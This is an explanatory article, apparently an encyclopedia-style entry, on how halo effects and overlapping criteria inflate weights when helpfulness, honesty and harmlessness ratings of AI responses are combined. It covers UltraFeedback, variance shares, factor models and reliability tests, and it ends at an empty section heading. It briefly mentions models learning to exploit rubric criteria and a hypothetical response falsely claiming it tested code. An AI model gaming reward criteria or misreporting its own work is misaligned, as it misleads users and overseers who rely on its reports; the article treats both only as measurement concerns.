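# Double counting from halo effects and overlapping criteria in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness ratings

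## How separate ratings become one score

Developers who train and compare AI language models often score each response on several qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then add up the scores. Double counting happens when two of the scores largely measure the same thing, which then affects the total more than the developers intended, even if the weights look fair. Psychologists found a version of this problem a century ago, when army officers rated their men on several traits and seemed to give each man similar ratings on all of them.

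*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a large collection of rated responses, includes several answers to a question about what the @ symbol does in Python, a programming language. One answer is long and confident, with a code example and a closing summary, but it covers only one use of the symbol, making a special kind of function, and its example has faults. A shorter answer is correct. The automatic scorer that Cui and colleagues trained gave the shorter answer a higher score. A human rater who knows little Python and has many answers left to rate might favor the long one.

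Suppose this rater marks both answers from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria, and the final score is the unweighted average. The marks below are invented.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, correct answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Long answer, judged point by point | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Long answer, fluency adds a mark for helpfulness | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |
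| Long answer, fluency adds a mark for helpfulness and for honesty | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |

If the rater gives one undeserved mark for fluent style, the two answers tie (third row). If the rater gives another mark for the same style under honesty, the partly wrong answer wins (fourth row), even though the rater has learned nothing more about it.

### The three criteria

A criterion is one quality that raters score separately. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked and gives them something useful. Harmlessness is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm to the user or anyone else. The two scores can differ. For example, a flat refusal to explain how to make a poison scores well on harmlessness but badly on helpfulness.

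Honesty needs more care because people easily confuse it with accuracy. A response is accurate if its statements match the facts, and honest if the model asserts nothing it believes false and does not present a guess as knowledge. A model that repeats a wrong date it learned from bad data is inaccurate but still honest. If it instead gives a date other than its best estimate, and that date happens to be correct, it is accurate but dishonest.

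Raters can't see what a model believes, so in practice they score honesty by a visible substitute in the text. Cui and colleagues define honesty as a model knowing what it does and does not know and expressing its uncertainty. They distinguish it from truthfulness, which requires output grounded in the instructions and in real-world knowledge, without self-contradiction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) includes rating instructions that turn the honesty definition into a scale. A correct and confident answer gets 5, and a confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, the lowest mark, whether or not the model believed it.

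### Who rates, and how the scores combine

The raters are people, model judges and reward models. A model judge is a language model that a developer prompts to rate responses. A reward model is trained to predict ratings or preferences, and developers use its predictions to train other models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines four open datasets, in which model judges supply far more data than people do. The two datasets with model judges contain about 61,000 and 270,000 pairs of responses, and the two with human preferences contain about 7,000 and 22,000.

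Neither human nor model judges are a firm standard for checking the other. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses. The students could choose a tie, so random answers would agree a third of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, which served as the model judge, agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average. Pairs of students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time.

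Whoever rates, the step from several scores to one is usually a weighted sum. If a response receives scores $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$ on $k$ criteria, and the developer assigns them weights $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_k$, the composite score is

$$C = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k.$$

When the weights add up to one, the composite stays on the same scale as the original ratings, and equal weights give the plain average. The weights can also vary. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model that predicts scores on 19 qualities and sets the weights separately for each prompt. They reasoned that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites dangerous content and little when a user wants help with mathematics.

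Training usually uses only the order of the composite scores. A developer compares two responses to one prompt, labels the one with the higher composite "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains on many such pairs. As Wang and colleagues point out, a pair with scores of 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3. A small undeserved bonus can therefore reverse the labels when the scores are close, as in the table above, but has no effect on them when the scores are far apart.

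### UltraFeedback's four ratings

To build UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one, which gave 255,864 responses. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects, each with its own written scale: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses to an instruction together and had to give a reason for each score. Cui and colleagues split the assessment into aspects to reduce ambiguity and make the judging easier. To train their reward model, they averaged the four scores, so each aspect had a nominal weight of one quarter.

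In a separate step, GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response and gave it one overall mark from 1 to 10, so later users of the data could choose between the overall mark and the aspect ratings. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the overall mark, and kept a pair only if the best and worst responses differed by at least 1.5. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found responses with an overall mark of 10 and a scathing critique. It had narrowed the problem down to roughly 2,000 examples when it decided to use the aspect ratings instead. Its published version of the dataset, listed in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, ranks responses by the average of the four aspect ratings.

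Later work also used that recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, uses a newer judge, GPT-4o, to score the same four aspects. The response with the highest mean becomes the chosen one, and a random response with a lower mean becomes the rejected one. In 2026, Melikidze and colleagues still used the four-aspect average to pick winners among responses from a pool of 30 models.

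Some evidence supports averaging the aspect scores. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback twice, once with pairs ordered by the overall score and once with pairs ordered by the average of the aspect scores. The average did slightly better across 11 benchmarks (61.0 against 60.3), with most of the gain in reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. Cui and colleagues found a similar gap between reward models, which predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time with the aspect scores and 69.9% with the overall score. But they noted that GPT-4 gave the aspect scores with four responses side by side and the overall scores one response at a time, so the comparison also reflects a difference in how GPT-4 was prompted. It doesn't show whether the four aspects should have equal weight, and an average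 can outperform a carelessly given overall score while still counting something twice.

UltraFeedback has no harmlessness rating, and Cui and colleagues chose not to add safety-oriented conversations. Harmlessness can therefore affect the average only to the extent that it correlates with the four aspects GPT-4 scored. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) provides a rough check on that correlation, using 500 random pairs from the dataset. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's chosen-and-rejected order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

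### Variance, standardized scores and correlation

Saying that two sets of scores "go along" with each other requires a measure. Suppose four responses have helpfulness scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3.5. Variance measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. It is the average of the squared differences between each score and the mean, which here is 1.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.12, and gives the spread in the same units as the scores.

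A standardized score gives a response's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The response with 5 for helpfulness lies 1.5 marks above the mean, so its standardized score is 1.5 / 1.12, or about 1.34. Standardizing matters for composites because a criterion whose scores vary little has little influence. If nearly every response gets 5 for harmlessness, that criterion can hardly change the order of the responses, whatever weight the developer gives it. UltraFeedback's average uses the raw scores, so its equal weights can give the four aspects equal influence only if their scores are equally spread.

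Correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Standardize both sets, multiply the two standardized scores of each response, and average the products:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,\text{helpful}}\; z_{i,\text{honest}}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $z$ is a standardized score. The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the two sets line up perfectly, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. If the four responses above get 3, 2, 5 and 4 for honesty, the correlation is 0.6.

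The correlation between criteria depends on which responses are included. When very weak answers are mixed with very strong ones, scores on most criteria will rise together. The correlation will usually shrink if the sample is limited to answers of similar quality.

### Thorndike and the halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed correlations of this kind in the separate ratings that US Army officers gave their men for physique, intelligence, leadership, character and general value to the service. Thorndike (1920) judged the correlations "too high and too even". For three of the raters, scores for physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, cites larger figures from his work for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. In those ratings, intelligence correlated .51 with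 physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character.

The evenness is suspicious because there is no obvious reason for a man's build to correlate with his intelligence almost as closely as his leadership does. Thorndike also argued that the correlations were too high, and he used flying to estimate what they should have been. Piloting is a rather specialized skill, and the cadets differed less among themselves than men in general do, so he reckoned that pilot skill and general ability as an officer could hardly correlate above .40 in such a group. According to the textbook, the average correlation in the ratings was .67.

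Thorndike concluded that raters formed a general feeling about a man, as rather good or rather inferior, and let it influence their judgement of each separate quality. This is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression, or one salient quality, shifts the scores for other qualities. It can also lower scores, as when a rater dislikes one quality and marks the others down.

The argument depends on the accuracy of the .40 figure, which was an informed estimate. Someone who thinks that capable officers also make capable pilots would set the figure higher and find less halo in the same ratings. Evidence for a halo is always correlation beyond what the qualities themselves would produce, so it requires an independent estimate of how much correlation they would produce.

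### Four sources of correlation

Halo is one of four reasons why ratings for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may rise and fall together.

1. Real association between the qualities. Some responses are better in several respects at once, often because a more capable model wrote them. Correlation of this sort, called true covariance, exists in the responses whoever rates them. In UltraFeedback the GPT models scored best on all four aspects and larger models generally beat smaller ones, which looks like true covariance, though GPT-4 was itself the judge.

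2. The halo effect. The rater likes the response, or one thing about it, and marks it up on criteria where it has earned nothing.

3. A shared nuisance. Some feature that nobody meant to reward, such as length, raises several scores directly. Wang and colleagues found that most of the qualities in their reward model correlated highly with verbosity. No general impression need be involved: a rater may take extra detail as a sign of effort under helpfulness and as a sign of candour under honesty. Longer answers may also contain more that is useful, so a link with length is not pure nuisance.

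4. Overlapping definitions. The written criteria ask for the same thing under two names, as when the instructions of Melikidze and colleagues make correctness part of both helpfulness and honesty. A flawless rater who followed them to the letter would still produce correlated scores.

A correlation of 0.6 could come from any one of these, or from all of them at once. Only halo and nuisance are mistakes in the rating itself. Overlap comes from how the developer wrote the criteria, and true covariance may not be a fault.

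## How overlapping criteria gain weight

When two criteria are positively correlated, they usually move a response's composite score in the same direction, so together they affect the ranking more than two uncorrelated criteria with the same weights would. This happens whatever causes the correlation. The weights and correlations alone determine the size of the effect, but whether it is a mistake also depends on what the criteria mean and what the developer wanted the weights to do.

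### Each criterion's share of the variance

A composite score ranks responses by their differences, so one way to measure a criterion's influence is by how much of the composite's variance comes from it. The calculation uses covariance, which is correlation without standardization, so the two are equal for standardized scores. A criterion's covariance with itself is its variance.

From here on, $x_j$ is the standardized score on criterion $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $S$ is the weighted sum of the standardized scores. The variance of that sum is

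$$\text{Var}(S) = \sum_j w_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j) + \sum_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_j w_k\,\text{Cov}(x_j, x_k).$$

The first part adds up what each criterion contributes by itself. The second part adds the contributions of pairs, which grow as the criteria correlate more strongly. Every pair appears there twice, once in each order, so each of its two criteria can take one of the terms. The terms that belong to criterion $j$ then add up to $w_j\,\text{Cov}(x_j, S)$, and its share of the variance is

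$$\text{share}_j = \frac{w_j\,\text{Cov}(x_j, S)}{\text{Var}(S)}.$$

The criteria's shares add up to one. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of indices such as university league tables, traces this measure to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang, who called it the effective weight.

Suppose a composite score gives helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness a weight of one third each. Helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.9, and harmlessness correlates with neither. The covariance of helpfulness with the composite is (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or 0.633. For harmlessness it is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.333.

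| | Weight | Covariance with composite | Weight × covariance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.211 | 39.6% |
| Honesty | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.211 | 39.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 20.8% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.533 | 100% |

Helpfulness and honesty together supply 79% of the variance and harmlessness 21%, although their weights suggest 67% and 33%.

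Much of this shift happens at moderate correlations. The pair's share of the variance is 67% at a correlation of 0, 75% at 0.5, 79% at 0.9 and 80% at 1. At a correlation of 1, the two criteria have become a single dimension. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build country rankings, that dimension carries the sum of the two weights, which here is two thirds. Its share of the variance is higher, at 80%, because variance depends on the square of a weight, so a criterion with twice the weight of another contributes four times the variance. A developer who regards helpfulness and honesty as one quality, equal in importance to harmlessness, should therefore compare the 79% with 50% rather than 67%.

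Standardizing the scores removes differences in spread but doesn't change the correlations. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, call it a mistake to think that standardized scores with equal weights contribute equally to their sum. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and office work. Teaching and office work correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. They measure a criterion's influence by its squared correlation with the composite, which is about 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications.

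The gap in the three-criterion example is also wider by this other measure, at 0.75 for honesty and 0.21 for harmlessness, because a squared correlation counts all the variance that two criteria share toward each of them. So 79% is a reasonable figure for the pair's influence but not the only one. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their measure partly because variance shares can be negative. If harmlessness correlated at −0.6 with both other criteria, its share would be −8%. A higher harmlessness score would still raise any given response's composite, but responses with high harmlessness scores would tend to have slightly low composites because they would usually do worse on the other two criteria.

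### How merging two criteria changes the winner

Response A is one standard deviation above average on helpfulness and honesty, and one and a half below on harmlessness. Response B is average on everything. The last two columns give their composite scores, first with three equally weighted criteria and then with helpfulness and honesty merged into one criterion that has half the total weight.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Three criteria | Two criteria |
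|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same ratings, A wins when scored on three criteria but loses when scored on two. It wins whenever helpfulness and honesty together have more than 60% of the weight. A developer who splits one criterion into two and then makes the weights equal again can cross that threshold without noticing.

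If the scores in the running example follow a normal distribution, the three-criterion and two-criterion composites rank roughly 10% of randomly drawn pairs in opposite order, so those pairs would get opposite labels in training.

Overlap can be much heavier in a rubric, a written list of criteria, often generated by a language model for one prompt. *ARCO* (2026), which trains AI agents with generated rubrics, shows one rubric with seven identical criteria and another with seven different wordings of one theme. These examples don't establish how common the problem is. If a rubric had seven copies of one criterion and one unrelated criterion, all with equal weight and variance, the copies would account for 98% of the variance in the total score.

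*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, while a less informative answer makes a recommendation. Under equal weights, the second answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Repetition also makes a requirement hard to remove. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training method that leaves out criteria at random so that a model can't learn to exploit any one of them. If each criterion has a 20% chance of being left out, a requirement that appears in one criterion is absent 20% of the time, but a requirement that appears in three is absent only 0.8% of the time.

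### Different causes, the same correlation

The ratings that make A win could be accurate, or they could come from a rater who liked A and marked it up twice. To see the difference, write the score of response $i$ on criterion $j$ as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{ij} = q_{ij} + a_j g_i + b_j l_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the response's true quality on that criterion, $g_i$ is the rater's general impression of the response, $l_i$ is its length, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The numbers $a_j$ and $b_j$ say how strongly impression and length affect criterion $j$. If the four parts are unrelated to one another, and the noise on one criterion is unrelated to the noise on the next, the covariance between helpfulness (1) and honesty (2) is

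$$\text{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = \text{Cov}(q_1, q_2) + a_1 a_2\,\text{Var}(g) + b_1 b_2\,\text{Var}(l).$$

Very different situations can produce the same total of 0.9.

| | From true quality | From impression | From length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses really are good or bad at both | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Halo effect | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rater rewards length | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
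| Mixture | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If impression and length don't affect harmlessness ratings, and true harmlessness is unrelated to the true quality of the other two criteria, all four situations also give the same correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of criteria. A larger sample would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise, but separating it into parts requires further information, such as a second rater's scores or the lengths of the responses. The parts are even harder to separate in real ratings, because a rater's impression partly reflects true quality and good answers are often longer, which adds more terms to the covariance.

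This equation has no separate term for overlapping definitions. If the instructions make correctness part of both helpfulness and honesty, correctness contributes to both $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the overlap is indistinguishable from true covariance.

The comparison between A and B depends on why A's honesty score is high. If the score is high only because the rater liked A, and A's honesty is really average, its true scores are (1, 0, −1.5). Its composite is then −0.17, and it loses to B with the weights unchanged. If A deserves the score, the rating is correct, and the only remaining question is whether honesty should have its own weight.

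Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use a similar model for rubrics. They treat each criterion's verdict on a pair of responses as a signal about which response is truly better, plus noise. The upper limit they derive for the chance of picking the wrong response falls as this ratio rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

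where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ the strength of each criterion's signal, and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances of the noise. Take two criteria with equally strong signals and equally large errors. Adding the second to the first doubles the ratio if their errors are unrelated, but raises it by only 5% if the errors correlate at 0.9. Shen and colleagues compare this to a physician with two blood tests, CRP and ESR, which both indicate inflammation and should not count as independent evidence.

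In this model, agreement between criteria does harm only when it comes from shared errors, not when both criteria track the truth. But Shen and colleagues adjust the weights using covariances estimated from responses without preference labels, and those covariances mix the two kinds of agreement. The model also assumes that the criteria are evidence about a single fact, which response is better. That assumption suits the physician, who wants to know whether the patient has an inflammation, but not a developer who wants both helpfulness and honesty for their own sake.

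### Statistical dependence and dependence of values

Decision analysts, who study choices between options with several objectives, distinguish between these two cases. The condition that matters for adding scores is mutual preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discussed in 1976. It holds when the trade-offs someone would accept within any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the remaining criteria. Smith and Dyer (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, agree that this condition is enough to justify an additive score, given some technical assumptions.

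The condition concerns what a person values, not which options exist, so two qualities that correlate at 0.9 can still satisfy it. Helpfulness and harmlessness violate it even if their scores are uncorrelated, because the value of helpfulness depends on harmlessness. Clearer instructions make a response better if the user wants to bake bread and worse if the user wants to make a poison. A simple sum of the two scores misses this dependence. For such cases, Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, recommends finding out why the preferences depend on each other, then dividing the criteria into components or replacing them with criteria that are less dependent on each other.

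A thought experiment can show whether an honesty criterion counts helpfulness twice. Suppose two responses give a programmer the same working fix and are equally harmless, but one falsely claims that the model has tested it. If a developer prefers the response without the false claim, they value honesty for itself. If they don't care, they value honesty only because honest answers tend to be more useful, which the helpfulness score already counts. The same test works for a drug company that scores projects on medical need and commercial value. These scores will correlate because drugs for widespread, serious diseases often bring in more money. But if the company would choose the more needed of two equally profitable drugs, the scores measure different things it values.

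This test can show that honesty has some value of its own, but not that one third is the right weight. The developer may have chosen that weight partly because honesty makes answers useful, in which case part of it counts helpfulness a second time. The test also needs two responses that differ on only one criterion. If nobody can think of such a pair, the two definitions probably describe the same thing.

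Guidance on composite indices leaves builders to decide whether correlated indicators should get less weight. The OECD handbook suggests a rule of thumb for the correlation at which double counting becomes likely, but warns against relying on statistics alone. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website correlate at 0.88. The builder has to look at what the indicators are for to decide whether to give the pair less weight or treat each as a measure of a different aspect of how firms adopt technology. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* only advises builders to consider whether the weights should account for correlations.

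Rubric authors have written more specific rules about overlap in meaning, and these rules can conflict. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires each factual claim to appear in exactly one criterion, so that one error can't lower a response's score twice. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives guidelines for deciding whether one rubric already covers a criterion from another, based on whether the two criteria concern the same feature of the response, in the same context, for the same reason and purpose, and with the same stakes. "Rewards doing X" and "penalises failing to do X" therefore count as one criterion.

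When a model makes a false statement with complete confidence, raters should deduct marks only once under the rule against double penalties. Under the five-part comparison, they might properly deduct marks for both helpfulness and honesty, because the first criterion is meant to protect the user's task and the second is meant to protect the user from being misled. The second approach is more consistent with valuing the qualities separately, but it also makes it easy to defend almost any overlap by naming a second purpose.

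Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, keep similar criteria on purpose. They have a language model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a subject expert and an educator, and delete only exact duplicates. They argue that similar criteria from several roles may be a sign of importance, and that merging them would weaken that sign. But because one model plays all five roles, the similarity may show only what that model tends to write. The argument would be strong if five people had written the lists independently.

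### When extra influence is an error

Extra influence is clearly an error when it comes from something nobody meant to reward, such as a rater's liking for a response or padding that adds no information. It is also an error when two criteria record the same valued quality and the developer set each weight without accounting for the other criterion. If the developer knew about the repetition and wanted the quality to carry both weights, the composite works as intended, though a single criterion with a larger weight would make that choice easier to see. If helpfulness and honesty are valued separately and really occur together, a response that is good at both should receive credit for both.

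Beauducel and Kock would correct the influence even in that last case. They argue that if someone has good reasons for a set of weights, it is hard to justify letting the correlations in the data change them. Their method uses the correlations to find new weights that give each criterion its intended correlation with the composite. In the running example, it roughly halves the weights of helpfulness and honesty relative to harmlessness.

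There are good reasons for this view. People commonly read weights as importance, and some index builders set them by asking experts to divide 100 tokens among the criteria. A developer who gives harmlessness as many tokens as honesty would probably be surprised that harmlessness supplies only half as much of the variance. Because correlations depend on the sample, adding very weak models to the pool can also reduce the influence of harmlessness, although nobody decided that it should matter less. The correction also doesn't require working out how much of the 0.9 is halo, length or true quality.

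Changing the weights to restore a criterion's influence has a drawback, because weights in a sum also set how much of one criterion makes up for a lack of another. With equal weights, one standard deviation of honesty makes up for one standard deviation of harmlessness, whatever the correlations are. New weights change that trade-off in every comparison. Suppose two responses are equally helpful, but one is 1 standard deviation more honest and the other is 0.6 standard deviations more harmless. The more honest response scores higher under equal weights. After Beauducel and Kock's adjustment it scores lower, because honesty and helpfulness usually go together in other responses, even though the more honest response in this pair is no more helpful.

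When criteria correlate, a developer generally can't set both the exchange rates and the influence of each criterion. Sometimes the intended influence can't be achieved at all. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index, and found that in most of them no set of non-negative weights could give every component its stated importance.

If a developer wanted the three criteria to influence the ranking equally, correlation between the scores is a reason to adjust the weights, even if every rating is accurate. If the developer instead chose the weights by asking how much honesty to give up for a gain in harmlessness, correlation alone is no reason to change them.

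## Statistical tests for overlapping criteria

A developer can start looking for overlap between criteria using the scores already collected. Finding the cause of the overlap takes more data, usually from several questions about each criterion or several raters for each response. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Correlations and unreliable ratings

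The first step is to compute the correlation between every pair of criteria. Sheppard (2019), in *Checking Your Analytic Performance Rubrics for a Halo Effect*, did this in a spreadsheet with 122 sets of marks for students who had led a class discussion, and recommends using at least 50 sets. The rubric had five criteria, and the strongest of the ten correlations, 0.34, was between how easy the students were to understand and how well they introduced the topic. Sheppard resolved to judge the two separately, but also noted that such a correlation need not be a halo effect.

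Raw correlations are usually too low, because random errors in the ratings pull them toward zero. The correction requires the reliability of each score, which is the share of its variance that isn't noise. One way to estimate reliability is to have a rater score the same responses again some weeks later and correlate the two sets of scores. The corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}}.$$

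If helpfulness and honesty ratings correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.90. The two criteria are therefore nearly interchangeable, and overlap more than the raw correlation indicates.

The formula assumes that errors on one criterion are unrelated to errors on the other, and a halo effect breaks this assumption. A rater who liked a response in March will probably still like it in April, so the liking counts as reliable when scoring is repeated, and the correction inflates its contribution along with everything else. The 0.90 then describes the rater's stable opinion of the responses, which may not match their actual qualities.

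### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

A table of correlations becomes harder to read as the number of criteria grows. The 19 qualities in the reward model of Wang and colleagues, for example, form 171 pairs. Eigenvalues summarize such a table. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the standardized scores can have when the squared weights add up to one. Each later eigenvalue is the largest variance of such a sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier sums, and there are as many eigenvalues as criteria.

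In the running example, helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.9 and harmlessness correlates with neither.

| Weighted sum | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (Helpfulness + honesty) / √2 | 1.9 |
| Harmlessness | 1.0 |
| (Helpfulness − honesty) / √2 | 0.1 |

The eigenvalues add up to 3, the number of criteria. The difference between helpfulness and honesty accounts for only 0.1, or about 3% of the total, and with ordinary ratings much of that could be noise. The three scores therefore contain roughly two dimensions of information.

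Even unrelated criteria correlate slightly in a limited sample, which makes it harder to tell how many dimensions are real. An old rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, and because of these chance correlations it tends to keep too many. The psychologist John Horn proposed a better method, parallel analysis, in 1965. The analyst generates many sets of random scores with the same number of responses and criteria as the real data, then keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random sets.

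For three unrelated criteria and 200 responses, random scores give eigenvalues of roughly 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The running example's 1.9 is far above the first random value, but the 1.0 for harmlessness does not exceed the second, so parallel analysis keeps one dimension. This is correct, because parallel analysis counts dimensions that several criteria share, and harmlessness shares nothing with the other two. But a developer could easily misread "one dimension" as "one quality" and discard harmlessness, the only criterion that doesn't overlap with the others.

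### General and specific factors

A factor is an unobserved variable that accounts for correlations among several scores. A score's loading on a factor measures how strongly the score depends on it. To find out whether one thing runs through all the criteria, analysts fit a model with a general factor that affects every score and specific factors that each affect one group of scores. *Examining the Structure of Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale with Chinese Population*, a study of a psychological questionnaire, gives the model as

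$$X_i = \alpha_i G + \sum_j b_{ij} S_j + \delta_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the answer to question $i$, $G$ is the general factor, $S_j$ are the specific factors, $\alpha_i$ and $b_{ij}$ are the loadings, and $\delta_i$ is error. The factors are normally uncorrelated with one another, so each loading, squared, is a share of the question's variance.

This model needs several questions for each criterion, because a single score for each of three criteria gives only three correlations, too few to separate a general factor from specific ones. Suppose a rater answers four questions about helpfulness, such as whether the response addresses the request and whether the user could act on it, and four each about honesty and harmlessness. If every question loads 0.8 on the general factor and 0.3 on its own criterion's factor, two questions about the same criterion correlate at 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, and two questions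 about different criteria correlate at 0.64. The general factor accounts for 64% of the variance in each answer, the specific criterion for 9%, and noise for the remaining 27%.

A more common model gives each criterion its own factor and lets the factors correlate. It would fit these numbers equally well, and would describe three well-defined criteria that correlate at 0.88. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that models of this kind can look sound even when there is a general factor they don't show. Even the specific factors may have little to do with the qualities they are named after, because questions that have similar wording or appear in the same block also produce extra correlation. The 9% could simply result from putting four helpfulness questions on the same screen.

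The mathematics also doesn't determine what the general factor represents. It could be the capability of the models that wrote the responses, a rater's general impression, or a preference for longer responses. Checking whether estimates of the factor rise with response length or model size helps, but it is rarely decisive because more capable models may also write longer responses.

### Alpha, cross-loadings and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio

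Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the responses. For standardized scores, it depends only on the number of questions $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

The four helpfulness questions correlate at 0.73 and have an alpha of 0.92, which many researchers would call excellent. That alpha is not evidence that helpfulness differs from honesty, because the calculation doesn't include the honesty questions.

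The heterotrait-monotrait ratio does involve them. It divides the average correlation between questions about different criteria by the average correlation between questions about the same criterion:

$$\text{HTMT}_{12} = \frac{\bar r_{12}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{11} \times \bar r_{22}}}.$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.64 / 0.73 = 0.88. The usual threshold is 0.85, and a higher value suggests that the questions fail to separate the two criteria. In effect, the ratio corrects a correlation for unreliability, using agreement among a criterion's own questions to measure reliability.

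The table compares the example with a second case in which questions about helpfulness and honesty correlate at only 0.20.

| Correlation across criteria | Alpha, each criterion | Alpha, all eight questions | Heterotrait-monotrait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Alpha for each criterion is the same in both cases, although the criteria are clearly distinct only in the second. In the second case, alpha for all eight questions together is still 0.86, so a high alpha doesn't show that a set of questions measures one thing either. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, calls the belief that it does a widespread misconception.

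Alpha also rises with the number of questions. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats an old calculation for a questionnaire that covers three unrelated topics, where questions on the same topic correlate at 0.30. Alpha is 0.28 with six questions and 0.64 with 18. The same review warns that an alpha above 0.90 may come from near-identical questions.

Near-identical questions also distort the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, making the criteria look more distinct than they are. If the developer rewrites the helpfulness questions as paraphrases of one another and does the same for honesty, the correlations within each criterion might rise to 0.90. The ratio would then fall to 0.64 / 0.90 = 0.71, and the criteria would pass the test even though they overlap as much as before. The ratio also assumes that every question reflects its criterion equally well. *HTMT2* considers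 this unlikely in most studies and proposes a revised ratio without that assumption.

Overlap between criteria also shows up in cross-loadings, which are loadings on a factor that belongs to a different criterion. If honesty loads 0.75 on its own factor and 0.60 on the helpfulness factor, the ratio is 1.25. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which applied these tests to model judges, treats a ratio of 1 as no separation and 2 as strong separation. Analysts who specify the factors in advance often fix cross-loadings at zero, but few questions relate to only one thing, as *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models* points out. Fixing them at zero shifts the overlap to other parts of the model, typically as a higher correlation between the factors.

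Feuer and colleagues combined alpha, the cross-loading ratio and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio into one validity score between 0 and 1. Alpha contributes half of the score, so a perfectly consistent criterion that is indistinguishable from the others can still score 0.5. They also average the heterotrait-monotrait ratio over all other criteria, which can hide a single duplicate. If helpfulness has a ratio of 1.0 with honesty but 0.3 with each of three other criteria, the average is 0.475, well below the 0.85 threshold. The separate figures are more informative. In their data, alphas of about 0.90 or more occurred alongside correlations above 0.93 between most criteria.

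None of these tests can tell a halo effect from true covariance if one rater answered all the questions.

### Comparing raters with one another

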